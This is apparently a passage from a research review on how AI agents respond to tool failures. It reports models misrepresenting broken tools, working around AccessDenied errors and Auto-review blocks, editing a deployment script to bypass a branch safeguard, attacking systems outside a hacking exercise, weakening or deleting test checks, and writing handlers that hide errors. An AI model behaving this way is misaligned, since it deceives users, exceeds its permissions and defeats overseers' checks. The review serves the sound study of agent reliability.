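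OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simpler test. The model receives a question that normally requires a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. It fails if its final answer doesn't mention that the tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, failed 77.8% of the time and Astra 1.6%. That gap is nearly fiftyfold, but it was tenfold in an earlier version of the test, so the size of the improvement depends on the questions. In a set of coding tasks, Astra was also about a quarter as likely as Sol to misrepresent its work, for instance by claiming to have run checks it hadn't.

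OpenAI selected the coding tasks to provoke dishonest reports, and ran both tests without the standing instructions that its products use to prevent such reports. Readers can therefore use the rates to compare the models, but not to estimate how often users encounter the problem.

### What reduces false answers

Sethi and colleagues read the prompts that nine agent frameworks (software packages for building agents) send to the model, and found that none specified what the model should do when a tool fails. Some prompts also encourage the model to keep trying. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), which tests agents with deliberately broken tools, quotes this line from the default prompt of the smolagents framework: "Don't give up! You're in charge of solving the task".

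Sethi and colleagues found that 12% of responses were dishonest with the smolagents prompt and 10% with a neutral prompt that gave no instruction about tool results. The uncertainty ranges overlap almost completely, so there is little evidence that the smolagents prompt increased dishonesty. With the prompt from another framework, CrewAI, 25% of responses were dishonest, but the test procedure was different.

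Adding one sentence that required the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded or failed before answering had a much larger effect, reducing dishonest responses from 14.1% to 0.9%. The model's statement works like an error code, which the surrounding software can find with a simple text search. The 0.9% was measured only on failed calls, so it doesn't show whether the added sentence also makes a model report failure when a tool has worked.

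Kaynar and colleagues instructed agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. This reduced fabrication from 17% to 14% overall but didn't help with partial data, where the rate was 38% without the instruction and 40% with it. Such an instruction can't help when the model hasn't detected the problem. When they made the agents act without first writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17% to 26%, while the share of correct answers stayed the same.

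They also added a monitor that combined a second language model with ordinary code. The model stepped in when an agent kept retrying or gave up too soon, and the code checked whether the values in the final answer appeared in any tool result. Correct answers rose from 46% to 56% and fabrication fell to 11%. The monitoring model was stronger than any of the agents, which may explain part of this gain.

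With partial data, the monitor reduced fabrication only from 38% to 32%. It started watching only after an error appeared, and it never acted in 224 of these 324 runs. The final check didn't help much either, because a total calculated from half the rows agrees with the data the agent received.

### Carrying on after a refusal

Some errors deny the agent permission, and the agent should respect them instead of working around them. OpenAI tests this by starting each run just after the agent has hit a barrier, such as an AccessDenied error. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to do the task in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%.

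A related test uses Auto-review, a second model that checks certain commands and blocks the unsafe ones. When it blocks a command, it instructs the agent not to try anything substantially similar. Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and Astra never did. The two tests differ in other ways, but an explicit instruction may be easier for a model to act on than an error message alone.

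The Astra card summarises a UK AI Security Institute test that gives clearer evidence for this. The institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when the rules more explicitly prohibited it.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 past tasks from its own employees with Astra in place of the original model, while another model simulated the tools' responses. It describes two cases in which Astra carried on after a barrier:

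- A user asked Astra to add fake users to a workspace for testing. The normal interface refused access, so Astra opened an administrative connection and tried to create the memberships directly in the underlying database.
- A user asked Astra to deploy emergency changes from an unreviewed branch (a separate copy of the code). A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch. Astra edited the deployment script to make an exception and then attempted the deployment.

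Neither case affected a live system, because the tools were simulated. In the deployment case, the user had asked for what the safeguard was meant to prevent, so Astra had conflicting instructions. In the workspace case, the user wanted the accounts but had not approved bypassing the access controls. Behaviour this serious was rare. OpenAI's monitoring model flagged 34 of the replayed tasks for Astra (0.06%) and 73 for Sol.

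### The CRASH classes applied to agents

Kaynar and colleagues gave their monitor a list of five ways agents fail after an error. Four of these (endless retrying, giving up early, inventing an answer and misreading the error) resemble classes on the CRASH scale. The paper doesn't mention the scale, so the comparison is only an analogy.

For an agent, the counterpart of a Catastrophic failure is harm beyond its task. An agent stuck on a task may attack other systems to complete it. OpenAI tested for this using the hardest problems in ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which the agent has to capture a hidden "flag". It planted a second flag in nearby systems that were not part of the exercise. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on those systems in 55% of runs, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI built this test after its agents broke into the AI company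 Hugging Face in July 2026, an incident in which difficult ExploitGym problems played a central part.

An agent that keeps repeating a failing call resembles a Restart failure. *Same Error, Different Recovery* reports that agents tested in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* called the same tool at least three times in a row in up to 22% of trials. Some of those calls were probably reasonable, since a temporary fault may clear. Kaynar and colleagues counted only repeats of the same visibly failing call, and found three or more in 129 of 1,535 runs with persistent faults (8%). Agents seldom hang forever, because the surrounding software usually limits the number of steps, to 20 in this case.

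Retrying can also do damage. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a timeout that occurs after the server has begun or completed the action. If the agent resends a payment after such a timeout, the customer may pay twice.

Giving up corresponds to an Abort failure. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents know when to ask for help, gives an example in which Claude reasoned that a database task was impossible and submitted an empty result. This is a poor way to give up, because a user could think that no records matched.

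When an agent claims success after a failure, that corresponds to a Silent failure. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' runs, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported $32,000 as the "total revenue across all rows", when the correct figure was $48,750.

A Hindering failure returns the wrong error, and an agent does something similar when it blames the wrong cause. In an example from Sethi and colleagues, a tool for looking up account balances returns corrupted data, and the model replies that it cannot access account balances. The user may then ask for a permission that was not missing. Sethi and colleagues rarely saw this in their tests. They counted 12 such responses to 688 questions under the neutral prompt and one under the prompt that told the model to rely on the tool's result.

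POSIX specifies the correct response to many invalid calls, but no comparable standard specifies what an agent should do about a locked file. When Kaynar and colleagues allowed agents to change a file's permissions after the operating system had refused access, DeepSeek-V4's correct answers rose from 10% to 82%. They counted this workaround as successful recovery. A similar workaround would probably count as a failure in OpenAI's test of AccessDenied errors. Which judgement is right depends on why the file was locked and who locked it, and the error message may not include that information.

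Agents also vary from run to run. Ballista's failures were almost always repeatable, but an agent may fail a test today and pass it tomorrow. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this by running each task five times. If an agent succeeds in a share p of the runs, its consistency on that task is:

`consistency = (2p − 1)²`

An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1 for consistency, one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Consistency was low for all 15 models tested, so a tester can't assign an agent's response to a CRASH class from a single run. The tester has to report a rate for each class, and measuring the rates of rare classes such as Catastrophic takes a great many runs.

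Classifying the runs is hard too, because an agent may retry several times, give up on one tool and then invent an answer, all in a single run. Kaynar and colleagues asked two language models to sort 216 runs by type of behaviour, and the models agreed on 67% of them. The models agreed on 94% when they only had to judge whether the final answer was correct, fabricated or an honest failure.

The order of severity also changes for agents, as it does for fault-tolerant systems. Giving up with a clear explanation is often the best available outcome, and Kaynar and colleagues instruct their monitor to treat this as correct when the agent has no other way to reach the answer. A Silent failure is much worse for anyone who relies on the agent's work without checking it.

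### Whether more capable models cope better

Rabanser and colleagues also compared scores with and without injected failures. They tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They injected faults in connections, logins and tool calls with a probability of 20%, and calculated:

`fault robustness = min(accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, 1)`

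The score is an agent's success rate with faults divided by its normal success rate. An agent that solves 80% of tasks normally and 76% with faults scores 0.95, while one that solves 20% either way scores 1. Most models scored close to 1, so the faults lowered their success rates only slightly. Rewording the instructions hurt many of them more than the faults did.

This seems to conflict with Kaynar and colleagues' results, in which agents gave correct answers in fewer than half of the runs with faults. They put each fault in a tool the task needed, and most of their faults persisted. Three of their four agents also used smaller or older models. Leading models may therefore recover from occasional visible faults nearly every time, but not from lasting or hidden ones.

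The robustness ratio also counts only correct answers, so an agent that reports a broken tool scores zero on that task, the same as an agent that invents a result. In Kaynar and colleagues' table, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are close on correct answers, at 68% and 63%, but Haiku fabricated answers more than three times as often. The larger of the two Llama models, as expected, gave more correct answers and fewer fabricated ones than the smaller.

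OpenAI's models provide better evidence that general capability and the handling of failed tools or missing inputs can improve separately. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5.1 but answered far more questions about missing images. GPT-6 Sol failed the broken-search test about a sixteenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI found no clear improvement in its hacking ability and slightly lower scores in debugging research code. Something other than general capability must explain most of the improvement on the broken-search test.

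An agent's design may also affect how well it recovers from faults, though the evidence is thin. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2026) compared agents that alternate between reasoning and tool calls with Reflexion agents, which also reflect on their failures. The simpler agents recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%) and the Reflexion agents from 35 of 52 (67%). With so few faults, the difference could easily be due to chance. Gupta tested two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and found almost no difference in their overall reliability, although GPT-4o cost 82 times as much.

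### How often anyone measures this

The best-known agent benchmarks mostly don't test how AI systems behave in error states, though other work does. Of the six that Gupta lists, only one has even partial fault injection. Sethi and colleagues add that benchmarks that score task completion give the same mark to an invented value and a truthful report of failure.

The claim is out of date for research in 2026, though. Besides the studies above, *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) provides faults that other researchers can replay exactly, including error messages rewritten to mislead the agent. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) set the failed result in advance for each of 100 tasks, then check whether the agent, sometimes under pressure from the user, claims more than its evidence supports.

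At least one leading developer, OpenAI, also tests its models this way. According to its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI's tests for deception date back to the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, and the cards for GPT-5.2 and Astra include tests with broken tools. These cards are not evidence about Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI, and a buyer can't use OpenAI's figures to compare models from different developers.

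OpenAI's system cards don't form a continuous record, because the tests change. The broken-browsing test of 2025 and the broken-search test of 2026 measure different things, so GPT-5.2's 9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 78% don't show that the problem grew. The Astra card's section on deceiving users has no missing-image test, so it is unclear whether OpenAI has fixed the behaviour on which GPT-5.2 did worst.

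## What training teaches AI systems about errors

Successive OpenAI models respond very differently to broken tools and missing inputs, which suggests that training strongly affects this behaviour. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In post-training, developers shape its behaviour, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. If the grader rewards only finished tasks, the model gets no reward for honestly reporting that a tool has failed.

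### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks create the same incentive. They typically award one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know".

Suppose an agent has to find out which of five warehouses holds an item, but the inventory database is down. Reporting the problem scores 0. A guess is right 20% of the time, and a wrong guess costs nothing, so the expected score for guessing is:

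`0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2`

Guessing scores better than reporting the failure, and it still would if there were a hundred warehouses. Now suppose a wrong answer costs p points. The expected score becomes:

`0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × p`

Guessing scores zero on average when the penalty for a wrong answer is a quarter of a point. If the penalty is larger, the agent does better by reporting the failure. With a penalty of half a point, for example, guessing loses 0.2 points on average.

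The general rule is that answering pays only when the chance of being right is above t, if the penalty is:

`p = t / (1 − t)`

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 (Kalai and colleagues mistakenly give 2), and 90% requires 9. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the instructions for each question in established benchmarks, because a separate test for made-up answers has little influence if all the prominent benchmarks reward guessing. Some school and university entrance exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalized wrong answers in this way.

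Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. The nine include SWE-bench, which tests whether a model's changes to a program pass a set of unit tests.

A benchmark score isn't a training reward, so this shows only what developers would encourage if they optimised for these scores. The argument also applies only when the model has a sign that its answer may be wrong. In the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, an agent that received half the rows of a table usually had no such sign. An agent that is 95% confident in a total should answer even if a mistake loses 9 points, so penalties alone wouldn't prevent that kind of error.

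The incentive to guess is stronger if the grader sometimes accepts wrong answers. If it accepts a quarter of the wrong guesses in the warehouse example, a guess earns the point 40% of the time instead of 20%, and the penalty needed to discourage guessing rises from 0.25 to about 0.67. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that models may learn to trick fallible graders because successful attempts earn a high reward.

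Human graders often prefer confident, fluent answers to hesitant ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Developers use such judgements to train reward models, which grade other models' answers automatically. A reward model can therefore score a plausible made-up answer above an admission of ignorance.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) tested models on maths problems that lacked information needed for a solution, so the right response was to decline to answer. Standard reinforcement learning could reduce models' refusal rate by more than 80%.

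Telling a model not to guess doesn't always help. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Training on broken tools and impossible tasks

Developers can change the incentive by including tasks that the model can't complete and rewarding it for reporting this. OpenAI did so when it trained GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, using three kinds of task:

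- coding tasks with an obstacle the model could not remove, such as missing network access or a task too large to finish
- questions that required a tool, such as a web browser, which OpenAI had disabled or made return error codes
- requests without an essential input, such as a question about an image that wasn't there

OpenAI then compared the model with its predecessor, o3. The figures are the shares of responses that OpenAI classed as deceptive:

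| Test | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Broken browsing tool | 61% | 11% |
| Missing image | 87% | 9% |

These are large improvements, but it is unclear how much the new tasks contributed. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, and OpenAI's results don't include a version of GPT-5 without this training.

The rates also depend on what counts as deception. On a separate impossible coding task described in Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the measured rate fell from 57% to 2.1% when the company adopted a stricter definition.

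The three tests in the table closely resemble the training tasks, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of error. OpenAI also used AbstentionBench, a set of questions that are unanswerable or rest on false premises. GPT-5 Thinking declined 53% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 44% for o3. This much smaller gain suggests that the improvement carried over only partly, although OpenAI doesn't specify how much these questions differ from its training tasks.

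The gain on missing images may not have lasted. In the later tests described above, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 failed several times as often as GPT-5 had, though details of the test may have changed. With broken browsing tools, both failed slightly less often than GPT-5.

Shi and colleagues provide better evidence that such training can carry over. When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training data, models largely regained their ability to decline, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. They also improved on different kinds of maths problem and on factual questions. But the study did not cover errors such as a database timeout, which is very different from a maths problem with a missing number.

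The proportion of impossible tasks matters because a model could also learn to give up too easily. Suppose a model earns one point for solving a task or correctly reporting that it is impossible, and nothing otherwise. If 10% of tasks are impossible and the model can't tell which, giving up on every task by reporting it as impossible earns 0.1 points per task on average. Trying every time earns more if the model can solve at least 12% of the solvable tasks. If half the tasks are impossible, trying every time can never earn more than giving up. Developers therefore need to keep impossible tasks fairly rare or make them recognisable.

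OpenAI has also experimented with a separate reward for honesty. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes training a version of GPT-5 to follow some of its responses with a "confession" that listed the instructions it should have followed and how well it had followed them. A reward model graded the confession for completeness and accuracy. One test asked for a program that ran in essentially no time, which is impossible. If a truthful confession doesn't reduce the reward for the task, the model has less to gain by hiding a failure.

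### Training on recovery

Reporting a failure is the right response only if the agent can't get around it. In *PALADIN*, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025) trained models to recover from tool failures. They inserted seven kinds of failure, including timeouts and badly formed results, into sessions from ToolBench, a public collection of recorded sessions in which models use tools. They cut off each affected session at the failure and had GPT-5 write a suitable continuation, such as retrying, correcting the request, switching to another tool or stopping. This produced more than 50,000 sessions.

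Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss, which is high when the model's predictions differ from the training examples. Vuddanti and colleagues added a term for the recovery steps:

`loss = loss on successful sessions + λ × loss on recovery steps`

A larger value of λ gives recovery more weight. When a tool failed while the trained agent was working, the system also looked up the most similar of about 55 prepared examples and applied the recovery action listed there. This lookup is close to a conventional error handler, since the researchers had chosen the responses in advance.

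The table gives the share of failures from which each model recovered:

| Model | Original model | Trained on successful sessions only | Trained on recovery | Trained on recovery, with lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 24% | 33% | 61% | 90% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 38% | 33% | 73% | 95% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 50% | 51% | 81% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 22% | 49% | 49% | 80% |

For three of the four models, training on recovery worked much better than training on successful sessions alone. For Llama it made no difference, and all the extra benefit came from the lookup. The lookup added 15 to 31 percentage points for each model.

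Training on recovery also reduced false claims of success. Without the lookup, the share of failures that Llama falsely reported as successes fell from 82% to 43%, and AM-Thinking's share fell from 40% to 27%. With the lookup, the shares were 19% for Llama and 11% for AM-Thinking.

These results have a serious weakness because GPT-5 wrote the recovery steps, simulated the tools and did the grading. Models trained to imitate GPT-5's recoveries might score well partly because GPT-5 also graded them. The tests would be more convincing with real tools and ordinary code to check the outcomes.

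It is also unclear how well the training carried over to unfamiliar errors. Vuddanti and colleagues report that their agents kept 95.2% of their recovery performance on tools they had not seen in training. But the reported recovery rates for unseen errors match the main results for all four models after rounding, so the two sets of figures may not come from separate tests.

### What developers disclose

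Vuddanti and colleagues write that existing methods of training agents optimise only for success. That may be true of much public research, including the ToolBench agent in their comparison, but it was already untrue of OpenAI, which had published its account of training GPT-5 on broken tools and impossible tasks a month earlier.

OpenAI describes the kinds of task and the behaviour it rewarded, but not how many such tasks it used, what share of training they made up or how a grader decided whether an admission was honest. Outsiders can't repeat the training from this description or work out which part of it helped.

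Later OpenAI documents contain more detail about testing than about training. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI describes reinforcement learning only in general terms, as a process in which models learn to refine their thinking and try different strategies. The company may still train models on broken tools, and other developers may do so without disclosing it.

### Error handling in code that models write

Language models also write error handlers that run long after the model has finished. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 counts by Google and Microsoft that put AI's share of each company's new code above 20%. If models tend to write handlers that hide errors, they could spread the weakness that Yuan and colleagues found in distributed systems.

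In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) makes the most direct comparison with human code. He wrote a program that scans code for 15 patterns that can hide a failure, two of which need a human reviewer. In his example of a bad handler, a function tries to save data and, if that fails, logs a warning and returns `{"status": "ok"}`. The caller gets the same answer whether or not the data was saved, which would be a Silent failure on the CRASH scale.

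Parris scanned 955 files from changes that AI agents had submitted to public projects and 955 files by human programmers, matched by programming language and size. The AI files averaged 0.435 serious findings each, 1.8 times the average of 0.242 for the human files. The AI average was higher in all three languages studied, Python, JavaScript and TypeScript.

Individual patterns gave a more mixed picture:

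| Pattern | AI files | Human files |
|---|---|---|
| Handler swallows or neutralises an exception | 263 | 185 |
| Safety checks relaxed in some environments | 23 | 13 |
| Uncertain output presented as reliable | 43 | 45 |
| Scattered fallbacks | 33 | 35 |
| Return value that doesn't distinguish "nothing found" from "failed" | 30 | 32 |
| Background task that nothing supervises | 80 | 96 |

The AI files had 42% more handlers that swallowed exceptions than the human files did, but about as many fallbacks and ambiguous return values. The comparison therefore doesn't support the claim that models return made-up default values more often than people do.

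A few files can easily change such results. Parris's earlier pilot, with 300 files from each group, found no difference in Python. In TypeScript, human code looked worse than AI code until Parris removed one file that contained 22 of the 32 serious findings. The larger study limited each project to four files, which should reduce this problem.

Parris also wrote the scanner and chose its patterns after seeing AI-written code fail in this way, so other researchers need to repeat the comparison. The scanner counts suspicious patterns, some of which may be harmless. Files matched by size and language can also do different jobs, and code that sends requests to servers needs more error handlers than code that formats text.

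Other studies lack a human comparison but examine far more code. Liu and colleagues collected 302,579 changes to public projects that carried a marker of one of five AI coding assistants. They ran code-checking tools on the files before and after each change to find the problems it introduced. The most common was broad exception handling, which is closely related to the over-catch. Its 41,374 cases made up 8.5% of all the problems and 14.9% of those in Python.

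In one example, Claude Code wrote a Python handler for ArchiveBox, a tool for saving web pages. The handler used `except: pass` to catch and ignore every exception while loading a data file. The developers fixed it within hours, but 22.7% of all the problems Liu and colleagues tracked were still in the latest version of the code.

The 41,374 cases amount to about one for every seven changes, but they all came from the 9% of changes that introduced any problem. AI assistants also fixed slightly more code smells (signs that code will be hard to maintain, including broad exception handling) than they introduced, 439,817 against 432,748. The study has no figures for human changes over the same period, so it cannot show whether AI assistants write broad handlers more often than people do.

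*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) looked at how people revised code that agents had submitted to projects on GitHub. Some revisions repaired handlers that treated serious errors as recoverable, as happened in the HBase region split. However, people did not spend significantly more effort revising the agents' submissions than revising those by other people.

Models also leave out error handlers. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) examined build files, the scripts that turn source code into a finished program. In 66 files where AI changes introduced new problems, 63 of the 364 problems were cases of missing error handling. AI changes improved another 31 files.

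### Evidence that human code is no better

Several comparisons have not found AI-written code to be generally worse than human-written code. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) compared Python solutions to programming problems at three levels of difficulty. The models' solutions had fewer bugs overall and took less effort to fix, but at the hardest level they sometimes had structural problems that the human solutions didn't.

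*Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (2025) found an exception-handling mistake typical of human Python code. In 10,108 cases, a handler raised a new exception without linking it to the original, which makes the cause harder to trace. The most common defects in AI code were quite different.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) reports that all three models tested very often wrote functions that accepted an argument and never used it. Such a function can't reject an invalid value for that argument, so a caller who passes one may get no sign that anything is wrong.

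These findings are compatible with Parris's because the two sets of findings concern different kinds of code. A short programming problem usually involves no network, disk or other program that could fail, so its solution needs few error handlers. A low bug count on such problems is therefore weak evidence about the handlers a model writes for a database. The number of swallowed exceptions in agents' code is also a poor guide to its other bugs.

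### Possible causes

Parris suggests that models swallow exceptions for the same reason they guess. People who rate generated code may notice a crash but overlook a wrong result, so training would favour code that keeps running. He calls this a hypothesis and has not tested it. He proposes giving a model the same coding tasks before and after training on human feedback, to separate the effect of the feedback from behaviour learned in pretraining.

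The habits of human programmers are a plausible alternative cause. People wrote empty error handlers long before language models existed, as Yuan and colleagues found in nine widely used systems, and models learn from human code. This would explain why models write bad handlers, but not why they would write more of them than people do.

A third possibility is that the feedback agents receive while working encourages them to hide errors. *Executable but Unfaithful* (2026) studied automated tests written by the model DeepSeek, alone and inside three coding agents that could run and repair the tests. The tests used mocks, which stand in for real components such as a payment server and let a test check that the program called them correctly. When the agents' tests fell short, the fault was in those checks in 67% of cases in Java and 82% in Python. The agents often made a failing test pass by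 weakening or deleting its checks. DeepSeek alone, which could not run the tests, mostly made other mistakes.

A tool that fails without reporting an error can also lead an agent to write worse code. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes an agent fixing a bug in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. The agent ran an editing command whose search pattern matched nothing, so the file did not change, but the command still returned 0, the code for success. The agent concluded that its fix was wrong and replaced it with a worse one. The same study found that models often hard-coded a value that suited one operating system where a human programmer had called a library function that worked on all of them.

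There are also signs that models' failures have become harder to notice as the models have improved. hapticpaper's *AI coding assistants are getting worse* (2026) summarises an article by Jamie Twiss, who asked several versions of ChatGPT to fix a program that used a column missing from its data. Older versions tended to point out the missing column or add a check for it. Twiss argues that newer assistants more often produce code that runs but is subtly wrong. This was a small test by one user, and by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5 did much better than o3 on impossible coding tasks.

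OpenAI also addresses the problem through instructions. The prompt recommended in its *Codex Prompting Guide* warns the coding model against "broad catches or silent defaults" and "success-shaped fallbacks", and tells it to report errors explicitly. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.3-Codex gives the same instruction. The wording closely matches the pattern Parris describes, which suggests that OpenAI considers the habit common enough to warn against, though the guides don't measure how often it occurs.
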